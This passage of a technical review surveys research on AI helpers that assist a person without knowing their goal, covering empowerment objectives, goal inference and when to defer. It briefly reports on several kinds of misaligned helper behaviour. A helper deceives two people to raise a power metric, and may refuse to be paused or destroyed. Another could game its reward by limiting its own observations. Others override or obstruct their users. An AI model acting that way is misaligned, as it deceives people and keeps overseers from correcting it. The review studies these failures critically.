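$R_{\text{original}}$ covers concerns unrelated to the patron's particular goal, such as not bumping into people, and *c* sets the weight given to empowerment. In the paper's illustration, a robot controls four doors, A to D. Opening all of them is no better than opening B and C, because the person can't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

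Their gridworld contains blocks that are too heavy for the patron to move, but the helper can move them to any adjacent free cell. The patron is a simple program that heads straight for a goal cell. In the two situations they report in detail, the patron starts either in a corner, trapped by two blocks, or in the centre, with a block on each of its four sides. The helper sees the patron and the blocks but not the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

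The comparison helpers inferred the patron's goal by keeping a probability for each candidate cell and updating it after every move the patron made. Some considered every cell in the grid, and others considered only two. Each figure below comes from 100 trials with randomly placed goals. A trial failed if the patron hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps, and the mean number of steps excludes failed trials.

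| Helper | Patron in corner: success (mean steps) | Patron in centre: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
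| Maximises a cheaper substitute | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

When goal inference failed, the helper had usually moved a block onto the goal because it was wrong or still unsure about where the goal was. The patron then walked up to the block and waited. Because the patron had stopped moving, the helper got no further evidence about the goal, and the two remained stuck until time ran out. A helper maximising empowerment would move the block away without knowing what was under it. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods by switching to empowerment when inference gets stuck.

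The empowerment helper didn't know the patron's goal, and this slowed the patron down. In the centre, the patron took about two and a half times as many steps as one whose helper knew the goal. The step counts for the goal-inference helpers call for more caution. The helper that considered every cell has a very low average in the centre, 2.27 steps, but that average covers only the half of the trials that it didn't ruin.

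These two situations resemble the Door scenario more than the Dead End. The patron always starts out shut in, so whatever its goal is, it needs somebody to move a block, which the helper's objective already favours. Some of the random goals may have been in corners, where Du and colleagues say empowerment is lowest, and it is mildly reassuring that the helper didn't wall those off. But the experiment doesn't test whether a helper leaves a patron alone when the patron is already free to move and wants to go somewhere cramped.

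### Landing a spacecraft

In their other experiment, Du and colleagues had people play the game Lunar Lander with help from a copilot. The player uses one main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags at a random site, which most people find very hard. The copilot receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It replaces the player's input only when it estimates that the input is worse than the best available action by more than a set margin.

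Unlike the helper at the door, this copilot learns from the patron's success. Its reward during training depends on landing at the right site, although it can't see where that is. The reward also includes a bonus for empowerment. Computing empowerment exactly would be too slow with a person waiting at the controls, so Du and colleagues use the faster substitute in the last row of the table above. They simulate 10 random continuations from the current state and take the variance of the craft's final positions.

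Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, and only indirectly how many there are. If a patron is equally likely to end up at either of two points 20 cells apart, the variance is 100. If it is equally likely to end up in any of 11 neighbouring cells in a row, the variance is 10. A helper using this substitute would prefer the first situation, although the second offers more options. It would also judge the patron to have more control wherever random disturbances scatter the craft more widely. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes the same noise in every state.

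The first tests used simulated pilots with various handicaps. A fully trained pilot that could see the flags landed 58.2% of the time without help. The figures below are success rates in per cent, averaged over 10 training runs.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
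| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers only sideways | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Du and colleagues do not dwell on a conflict in the third row. The pilot that sometimes pressed the wrong button landed less often with the ordinary copilot than alone, 8.5% against 11.6%. The copilot did this harm even though it was rewarded for landing at the pilot's own site, an objective closer to the patron's than an option count could be. Presumably it couldn't tell from such erratic input where the pilot was trying to go. The bonus turned the harm into a large benefit, because mistakes are easier to correct in a craft that is easy to control, wherever the pilot is heading.

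Du and colleagues then tested the copilots with 20 people. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed, while the copilots kept learning from them. A major benefit of testing with people is that the patron's behaviour isn't held fixed. Players landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Du and colleagues don't report how often the players landed alone, so we can't tell how much either copilot improved on having no help.

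The players' own impressions were less clear. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked. The only difference that remained significant was that players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that it steadied and slowed the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters, a tradeoff most of them found manageable.

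### Choosing the settings without knowing the goal

The copilot was useful only within a range of values of *c*. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which gave the best landing rate. When *c* was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot to keep hovering. The bonus can't be used to detect this problem, because hovering raises it.

The horizon in the two corridor grids has the same problem. A designer can't choose it by looking at the helper's score. A patron that is allowed to stand still can reach at least as many cells in 12 steps as in 3, so the score rises with the horizon whether or not the patron ever eats. Franzmeyer and colleagues could tell good settings from bad ones because they knew the patron's goal was to eat the apple, even though the method is meant to work without that knowledge.

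Designers could reasonably choose the horizon using patrons whose goals they know, then keep it for patrons whose goals they don't. They tune nearly every learning system this way. However, there is reason to doubt that a good horizon in one world would suit another. Twelve steps is a long way in a grid only a few cells across, but in a large building it might not get the patron out of one corridor.

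These experiments, from 2020 to 2022, used simple learners in small worlds, so they are best seen as early demonstrations that an option-maximising helper can work but can also obstruct its patron. Later tests of the idea had mixed results. One attempt to reuse the choice reward failed, and when Yang and colleagues added a bystander to similar gridworlds, helpers that raised the patron's empowerment could lower the bystander's.

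## Can a better measure of the patron's power remove the conflict?

Simple counting caused part of the trouble in the corridor. Three later designs measure the patron's power more carefully, and each fixes some of the simple count's faults, but none gives the patron's actual goal more weight than the other goals it might have had.

### Effective empowerment

Classic empowerment measures the control a patron would have if it acted so as to have as much control as possible, which real patrons rarely do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure how much the patron's actual moves affect where it ends up. They call this *effective empowerment*:

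$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_P, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, I(a^P_t ; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a^P_t$ is the patron's action, $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later, and $I$ is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a patron at a fork goes left or right with equal probability, and each way leads to a room it then stays in. Its move gives one bit of information about where it ends up. If the helper locks both rooms, the move gives no information. But the move also gives no information if the patron always goes left, because an observer already knew where it would end up, so a determined patron still scores badly.

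Myers and colleagues estimate this quantity by *contrastive learning*, which trains neural networks to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. One network encodes the current state and both agents' actions, another encodes the same things without the patron's action, and a third encodes a later state. Training raises the match between a situation and the future that followed it, and lowers its match with futures taken from other moments. The difference between the two match scores, with and without the patron's action, then estimates

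$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s_t, a^P_t)}{P(s^+ \mid s_t)}$$

up to a constant, and the helper receives this as its reward. If going left makes the left-hand room twice as likely as it was before the patron moved, the helper gets one bit. It needs to see the patron's actions, but it needs neither a simulator nor a list of goals.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and the patron's return. They assume that the patron is Boltzmann-rational, that its reward function is equally likely to be any of the possible ones, and that every state stays reachable given enough time. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

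$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where *J* is the patron's return averaged over reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is how reliably the patron picks better moves. With β at 10 and an effective empowerment of 0.25, the average return must be at least 0.14.

This guarantee only sets a lower bound on the return, so a helper could raise effective empowerment while the return fell from 0.8 to 0.5. The bound also falls as the patron becomes more rational, to 0.07 when β is 20. Moreover, the guarantee applies only to an average over goals. The proof bounds effective empowerment by the information that the patron's actions carry about its reward function. A single patron with one fixed goal provides no such information, so the guarantee is empty in that case. The proof also assumes that the distant future does not depend on the present state, which excludes environments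 where an eaten apple never comes back.

Myers and colleagues tested the new method in the gridworld where Du and colleagues had a helper move blocks, using 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With 2 blocks, it learned more slowly than the older empowerment method but eventually matched it. With more blocks, it earned much more reward than the older method, which did worse than a helper moving at random.

They also used Overcooked, a cooking game in which the patron prepares dishes and the helper carries ingredients and plates. A program trained by imitation played the patron. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

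| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Myers and colleagues describe the older method as no better than random, but in two of the kitchens it was far worse. Compared with a random helper, the older method conflicts with the patron's objectives, and so does the helper that infers the reward in the Cramped Room. The effective-empowerment helper beat the random one in all three kitchens. The results don't include an idle or absent helper, so we can't tell whether this patron would have cooked as well alone.

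In one episode in the Coordination Ring, the helper waits for the patron to put an onion in an empty pot and then adds another, although a second pot is nearly full. Following the patron's lead makes the patron's choice of pot matter more, but it may not get soup served sooner, since the other pot needed fewer onions.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict remains. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason, but nothing in the objective prevents it from doing so. The researchers also warn that a helper able to restrict what it observes could raise its score that way. They had not yet tested the method with real people.

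### Power as the ability to reach many goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) starts from a list of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states, such as "the patron is in the far corner", and the patron achieves it by entering any state in the set. Heitzig and Potham designed the helper never to estimate which goal the patron has, because people's preferences change and can't be reliably inferred from their behaviour.

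For each goal, the helper predicts how the patron would pursue it. The model patron sometimes acts from habit and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, again with a parameter β. The model patron also assumes that the helper will do the worst thing the helper hasn't ruled out by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham admit that this pessimism isn't realistic, and include it to give the helper a reason to make commitments.

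The helper then computes $V(s,g)$, the discounted probability that such a patron achieves goal *g* from state *s*, and combines the results:

$$X(s) = \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad W(s) = \log_2 X(s)$$

*W* is the patron's power in bits. An exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to goals the patron can reliably achieve, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, a patron that can achieve either of two goals for certain has one bit of power. A patron with four possible goals but only an even chance of achieving whichever it picks has zero bits. The patron sliding to one of eight cells on the ice had 3 bits of entropic choice, but its power is −3 bits, so a helper has a strong reason to keep it off the ice.

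The pessimism is useful when the patron may want either task A or task B and the helper controls both. If the helper labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational patron has one bit of power. If the helper just does A, the patron has zero bits. If the helper leaves the buttons unlabelled, the patron can only press at random, and its power is −1 bit. The helper therefore does best by labelling the buttons and obeying them.

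A helper may have several patrons. It combines their power at each moment, here with the values from the gridworld experiment:

$$U(s) = -\left(\sum_i \frac{1}{X_i(s)}\right)^{1.1}$$

The fraction makes losses to a weak patron count heavily. Reducing someone from two certain options to one adds ½ to the sum, and no gain to a patron who already has two options can subtract as much as ½. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the helper from making people weak now so that they are stronger later. The helper "softly" maximises the discounted total of *U* over time, which means it picks better actions with higher probability but doesn't always pick the best one, in case the metric omits something important.

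In the gridworld, a locked door stands between the patron and a green square. Every open cell counts as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the helper fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. This result is encouraging, but Heitzig and Potham report no comparison helper, and the grid resembles the Door scenario more than the Dead End.

The allowance for human error does improve on empowerment. If each item on a menu achieves a different goal, an empowerment-maximiser adds as many items as it can. Heitzig and Potham show that their helper would stop at about

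$$k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

items, which is 19 when β is 3 and ζ is 2. With 19 items, such a patron picks the right one about 53% of the time. With 5 items it would manage 83%, provided its goal was among them. A helper that picked the 5 at random from the 19 would usually leave the goal out, so the longer menu is sensible for a helper that knows nothing. But a helper with good evidence about the goal could shorten the menu, and this one ignores such evidence.

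Heitzig and Potham work through several cases in which the patron may not get what it wants. In one, the helper can supply a pill that puts the patron into a permanent coma. For a patron with about 100 options and a helper with a discount factor of 0.99, the helper supplies the pill only if the patron's chance of taking it at each step is below roughly one in a million. Most people would approve of withholding the pill, but the formula makes no distinction between a coma and an equally final but wise choice.

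In another case, two people each do better if the other cooperates. With true beliefs about each other, one is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the helper convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. This lowers the sum in the formula from 10 to about 3.6, so the helper has a reason to deceive them both, at the expense of the one who was certain to succeed. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for creating false beliefs. They also find that if the helper is useful enough to people, it might refuse to let them destroy it or even pause it.

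They aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, because each occurs only when it raises total power. That defence works only if total power is what the patrons want. A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), proves that certain desired properties require particular formulas and limit the range of the parameters. This makes the metric less arbitrary, but it doesn't help a patron who wants something that scores low on it.

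### An assistant that stops at decisions

A designer can list the patron's options in a grid, but not all the programs a person might write. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts effective empowerment to a coding assistant, a language model that suggests what to type next. The paper starts from a familiar problem, in which a programmer accepts a large block of code from the assistant and then has to fix the part it guessed wrong.

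Their assistant learns from finished programs by the following procedure.

1. Cut a program off at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely each next stretch of the real program is, given only the text before the cut.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that stretch and then stop.

For instance, the assistant might complete the line that opens a loop but stop before the loop's contents, which depend on what the programmer is trying to do. Predictable text gives the patron little empowerment, or influence over the future, because the effective empowerment of the next token (a word or part of a word) can't exceed its entropy. The negative logarithm of the token's probability roughly estimates that entropy. By typing the predictable parts, the assistant brings the patron sooner to the points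 where the patron's choices matter.

The bound works in only one direction, so the assistant will sometimes stop where nothing is at stake. For example, whether a programmer names a variable "total" or "result" is hard to predict but makes no difference. The estimate also reflects what programmers usually write, so if this patron needs an unusual line where most would write a standard one, the assistant will confidently suggest the standard one.

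Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems, with other language models playing the programmer. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The middle column gives results for the best of the assistants trained on stretches of fixed or random length, and the last column for the better of two untrained versions.

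| Patron | Assistant | Stops at decisions | Trained on other lengths | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

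The assistant that stops at decisions did best in every row, though in the fifth its lead over the untrained assistant is about one standard error. With the Llama patron, training on other lengths made the assistant worse than no training. So where the suggestions end matters, not just whether the assistant has learned to imitate the patron. But the results don't include how many problems the patron solves alone, so they can't show that any of these assistants is better than none.

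Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the new assistant and the other an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the new one more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

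| | New assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions each from the new assistant and about 21 from the other. The new one was less of a nuisance because it gave people 125 fewer suggestions to read or ignore. Some of this benefit may come from brevity alone. Ellis and colleagues think people accept short suggestions more readily, and the study had no untrained assistant with equally short ones. They report people's preferences and keystrokes, but not whether people solved the problem more often.

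The threshold differed too. In the simulations, a stretch needed a total probability above about 80%, while in the user study about 6% was enough. Even a stretch of fairly likely tokens can have a total that low, since ten tokens with a 76% chance each have a combined probability of about 6%. Still, people in a pilot study preferred an assistant that guessed much further ahead than the one in the simulations. Which decisions "belong" to the patron therefore depends partly on a setting that Ellis and colleagues chose by asking people.

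This assistant avoids the worst of the corridor problem because it only offers text, which the patron can ignore, and so can't block anyone's way. A copilot at the controls or a robot in a hallway doesn't have this safeguard.

### Combining option-keeping with goal inference

If the measure of power is missing the patron's goal, a helper could keep the patron's options open until it is sure of the goal, and then pursue it. In the block-moving experiment by Du and colleagues, inferring the goal worked better than keeping options open only when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. *NOPA* (2023), which concerns assistants in simulated homes, notes that helpers acting on uncertain guesses often do damage, such as undoing goals the person has already achieved.

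The helper should switch from maximising empowerment to acting on its guess about the patron's goal only when its confidence is above *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the number of steps a correct guess saves and *C* is the number a wrong one adds. In the block-moving grid, with the patron in the centre, a helper that knew the goal saved the patron about 2.9 steps compared with one that maximised empowerment. If a wrong guess adds 5 steps, the helper should switch at about 63% confidence. If a wrong guess buries the goal under a block until time runs out after 1,000 steps, the helper needs about 99.7%. The confidence required therefore depends on the action, and a helper could reasonably act on a hunch when it can easily undo the result and wait for near-certainty when it can't.

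This rule requires the helper's confidence to be well calibrated, and it isn't when the patron's goal is missing from the helper's list. If the patron is heading for a cell just beyond candidate A, each step looks like evidence for A, and the helper may become almost certain of a goal the patron doesn't have. It would then stop keeping options open, even though keeping them open works better here. One remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these" and keep options open while that probability stays high.

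*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a helper that needs no switch. It assigns each possible goal a probability and takes the action with the best expected result across all of them. When many goals are likely, this favours actions that are useful for most of them. As evidence builds up, the helper gradually commits to one goal. The method uses a standard shortcut, assuming that the helper will know the goal from the next step on, so it places no value on asking or waiting to find out.

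A goal-inferring helper is similar to an option-keeper. When ζ is 1, Heitzig and Potham's *X* is proportional to the patron's average chance of success over all its possible goals. A goal-inferring helper computes the same average when it considers every goal equally likely. In this sense, the option-keeper is a goal-inferring helper that never updates its beliefs. In one calculation, Heitzig and Potham give more plausible goals more weight in the sum. A designer could use the helper's current beliefs as those weights.

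Better weights alone wouldn't be enough, though. *V* drops once the patron has achieved the goal, so a helper that is scored at every step would still do best by keeping the apple within reach but uneaten, even if it was certain the apple was the goal. The combined helper must also get credit when the patron succeeds, as it does when it minimises the expected cost of reaching the goal.

A combined design has more difficulty when the patron's options shrink. A patron sitting at the end of a corridor with its apple can reach few cells, and so can a patron trapped there. The helper should leave the first alone and free the second, but both have the same number of options. Only evidence about the patron's goal can distinguish the two cases, so a helper that falls back on keeping options open whenever it is unsure will sometimes try to free a patron that has just arrived where it wanted to be.

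## What goes wrong when the helper guesses the patron's goal?

A helper infers the patron's goal mostly by watching the patron move. The standard method is *inverse planning*, which works backward from the patron's moves to the goals that would explain them.

The helper begins with a *prior*, the probability $P(g)$ it gives to each goal *g* before the patron moves. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) every goal starts out equally likely, while in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) nearer goals start out more likely. The helper also needs a *likelihood*, the probability that a patron with goal *g* would make a given move. Most methods assume a Boltzmann-rational patron:

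$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the cost of reaching *g* if the patron makes move *a* in state *s*, and β is again how reliably the patron picks better moves. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the helper's belief after watching *t* moves:

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Suppose the patron stands between a top door and a bottom door, and the helper starts out 90% sure that the patron's goal is behind the top one. A step in the wrong direction leaves the patron two steps further from its goal than a step in the right one, so if β is 1, the patron steps the right way 88% of the time. If the patron steps down, the helper's probability that the goal is behind the bottom door rises from 10% to 45%. A second step down raises it to 86%, and a third to 98%.

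A helper can reliably infer the patron's goal from its actions only if it has the right model of the patron. If it assumes the patron plans well, it will treat a wrong turn as a sign of a different goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) reduces this problem by modelling patrons that plan imperfectly, and so may backtrack or make mistakes they can't undo.

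The helper can also mislead itself with its own behaviour. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* describes a helper that treats the patron's moves and its own as parts of one joint plan. If the helper has stood still so far, it infers that the patron's goal requires no help, so it keeps standing still. The helper can avoid this by counting only the patron's moves as evidence.

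### Two doors

Now suppose the helper can open only one of the two doors and can never undo the choice. The patron gets 1 if the right door opens and 0 otherwise. Opening the top door at once succeeds 90% of the time, but it always fails the 10% of patrons who have bottom goals.

If the helper instead waits for one move that fully reveals the goal, every patron gets 1 − *c*, where *c* is the return lost to the delay. On average, waiting is better when *c* is below 0.1. When *c* is 0.2, a helper that maximises expected return will open the top door immediately. A patron with a bottom goal then gets nothing, but would have got 0.8 if the helper had waited. The decision that is best on average therefore conflicts with the objectives of one patron in ten.

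Real moves rarely reveal the patron's goal with certainty. With β at 1, the top door is still the more likely goal, at 55%, after one step down. The helper would therefore open it whichever way the patron first stepped, so waiting for one move has no benefit. But two steps down would change the helper's choice, and waiting for two moves raises the success rate to about 96.5%. This is worthwhile if the total penalty for waiting two moves is less than 0.065. A helper that considers waiting for only one move at a time will never discover this benefit.

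The threshold also depends on the choice of door being irreversible. If the helper can correct a wrong choice for a penalty of *r*, opening the top door at once is worth 1 − 0.1*r* on average, and waiting is better only when the delay penalty *c* is below 0.1*r*. For example, if *r* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.03, the helper should open the door at once.

### A guess the patron can't correct

Waiting doesn't help if the patron's moves can't change the helper's guess about the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The patron adds one block, and then the helper adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

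The helper interprets the patron's move as if the patron were building alone. A patron that wants A has to place its block at the side, while one that wants B could start with either position. A side block is therefore half as likely under B as under A. If the helper's prior for A is *b*, a side block raises it to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

which is below one half whenever *b* is below one third. With *b* at 0.2, for example, the helper's belief in A rises only to 0.33, so it puts its own block on top and completes B. If the patron tries putting its block on top, the helper puts one at the side and completes B again. A patron that wants A can't get it by any move, however rationally it acts.

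As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the helper assume that the patron chooses moves partly for what they reveal. A patron that wants B can place its block on top with no disadvantage, so a block at the side must mean that the patron wants A. If the patron is perfectly rational, this reasoning makes the helper certain of A after one side block, whatever the helper's prior was.

The remedy relies on the patron following the same convention. A patron that wants B and puts its block at the side without thinking would now get A, whereas the literal helper with a low prior for A would have built B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the greater responsiveness is valuable even if the model of the patron is inaccurate, because it gives the patron more control. Their evidence is proofs and this toy example, so it doesn't show how often real people would send the wrong signal.

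### Training on mostly one goal

A trained helper with no explicit prior can still learn one from how often each goal comes up. *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), an anonymous study without peer review, tests this in a gridworld with a dividing wall, two doors and one key. The helper sees an image of the grid with the patron's goal removed. During training, the helper gets more reward the closer the patron is to the goal. It eventually learned to help, but more slowly than a helper that could see the goal.

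The anonymous researchers then trained helpers in episodes where most goals were in the top row. In one version, they replayed starting positions with unusual goals more often. They identified unusual goals by compressing the goal positions into a simpler representation and measuring how badly each could be reconstructed. They tested the best-performing helper from each kind of training in 10 episodes with mostly top-row goals and 10 with mostly bottom-row goals.

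| Training | Tests favouring the top row | Tests favouring the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0% |
| Unusual goals replayed more often | 40% | 70% |

The ordinary helper resembles one that always opens the top door. But with only ten episodes per test, the measured rates are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 26% to 88%, and the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as 31%. If the true rates were equal, a difference as large as the one between 60% and 40% would arise by chance about two times in three. The difference between 0% and 70% is much harder to explain by chance, but it compares just two selected helpers. Another training run could have given different results, so this difference is weak evidence about the training methods.

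Taken at face value, the figures also show a trade-off, since ordinary training would give a higher average success rate than replaying rare goals if more than about 78% of episodes were of the top-row kind. Replaying rare goals changes which patrons the helper serves well, but a helper that got better at inferring goals from the patron's moves could serve both groups better.

The anonymous researchers also trained a helper on their version of the choice reward from Franzmeyer and colleagues. It learned almost nothing, and its episodes ran to about the 1,000-step limit. The failure may be due to their implementation, because they don't report the helper's horizon or discount factor, the two settings that determined the outcome in the corridor.

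In a final test, the researchers moved the patron's goal during some episodes. They expected a helper trained on fixed goals to block a corridor so that the patron stayed near its goal, and a helper trained on moving goals to leave the corridor open. Instead, the helper mostly stood still. The researchers suspected that the reward was the cause and began trying another, but they didn't finish, so the test was inconclusive.

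### Patrons that change their goals

The posterior formula assumes that the patron's goal stays the same. If the patron takes ten steps towards the top door and then changes its mind, it has to take ten steps down just to return the helper to its original 90% belief in the top door.

*ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a test for helpers whose patron's goal changes. Blocks of three colours cover a tenth of a 32-by-32 grid, and either agent can collect them. Only the patron knows which colour is the current goal, and the goal changes with a probability of about 2% at each step. The two agents share the rewards, and the helper learns by a standard reinforcement learning method while the patron's policy is frozen.

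The helper's learned policy depended mainly on the average value of a random block. When a correct block was worth +4 and a wrong one −1, the helper collected every colour. When a correct block was worth only +1, it collected nothing. Neither policy required watching the patron. The helper often picked the right colour only when a correct block was worth +2, which made a random block worth zero on average, and even then it collected some wrong ones.

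A simple hand-written helper, which headed for the nearest block of whatever colour the patron had last collected, did better than all three trained helpers. The patron's behaviour therefore contained the information the trained helpers needed, though Risukhin and colleagues used only one random seed for each of them. They also found that the reward varied little with how often the goal changed, even when it never changed. Changing goals can't be the whole difficulty, and they suggest that rare rewards are part of it.

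The copying helper could be improved by letting its confidence fade. The game redraws the goal colour about once every 32 steps, and a third of the time it draws the same colour again. If the patron has collected nothing for *n* steps, the last colour is still correct with probability

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^n$$

ignoring any clues from where the patron is walking. This first falls below one half after 44 steps. With rewards of +1 and −1, the helper should then stop collecting until it sees the patron collect another block.

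### Waiting, asking and undoing

A helper can avoid acting too early by keeping several guesses open. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to list possible goals with a probability for each. The training rewards lists that explain the patron's moves and adds a bonus for spreading the probability over several goals. In a gridworld where the patron wants to put two blocks of particular colours together, these helpers sped up the task by 23.0% and 24.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block. Both ran without extended reasoning to allow real-time responses, so the result may not hold for slower or newer models.

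Zhang and colleagues ran tests in simulated homes to see which parts of the method mattered. The full version sped up tasks by 19.1%, compared with 10.3% when the model made only one guess and 5.2% without the bonus for spreading probability. In a study with 12 people, the helper sped up tasks by 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures measure only the benefit to the patron, and a helper that has the right goal can still freeze a bystander in place.

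A helper can also watch the patron before it starts helping. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021), the helper watches the patron navigate several 7-by-7 grids alone, then opens a shortcut for it in a new grid. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a robot that holds back during the task itself, stepping in only when a false belief or an unmet need stops the person from making progress.

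A helper can be useful before the patron reveals its goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies what the helper should do in the meantime. The solution trades off expected reward against the ability to serve many possible goals later. The helper in *NOPA* does something similar on a smaller scale. If it knows that the patron needs plates but not which table they are for, it hands them to the patron. If it picks up a fork and then learns that nobody needs it, it puts the fork back. When the helper didn't put unneeded objects back, it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home, although the patron finished only slightly more slowly.

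Asking is often faster than waiting for an informative move, but questions take up the patron's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model helper that simulates the possible answers to a question and estimates how well it could act after hearing them. It asks only if this value, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the value of acting now. At the two doors, it would ask about the patron's destination but not the patron's favourite colour, even if it were less certain about the colour.

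The helper was tested on cooking tasks for simulated patrons with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other patrons' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden ones. A model fine-tuned to ask questions asked about five times as many but satisfied 44%. A helper that always asked also did worse, by about 6 percentage points, so asking more questions didn't guarantee better help.

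In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the patron correct the helper after a wrong answer. The helper then asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell, as the two-door calculation predicts when mistakes are easy to undo. By contrast, general reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when given more computation, whether or not a question would have helped. The helper's main weakness is that it looks only one exchange ahead, so it can miss the value of two questions that are useful only together. Another limitation is that language models played the patrons, and real people may give vaguer answers. *CLEAT* (2026) takes a related approach, but trains the agent to predict when a question is worth asking.

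In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the helper doesn't know the patron's goal or biases, but it can only give advice, which the patron can ignore. A wrong guess therefore does less harm, provided the patron recognises bad advice. A helper that acts directly lacks this protection. If its prior favours the top door strongly enough, it may open that door even after the patron has asked for the bottom one.

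## When should the helper defer to the patron?

A helper that opens the top door when the patron asked for the bottom one treats the request as evidence and decides for itself. Whether it should do as asked depends largely on which of the two is more likely to be wrong. Researchers mostly study this question in the assistance game, a two-player model in which both players share a reward that only the patron knows. The helper in this game has no aims of its own, so it disobeys only when it thinks disobeying is better for the patron.

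### One reward, unequal information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as

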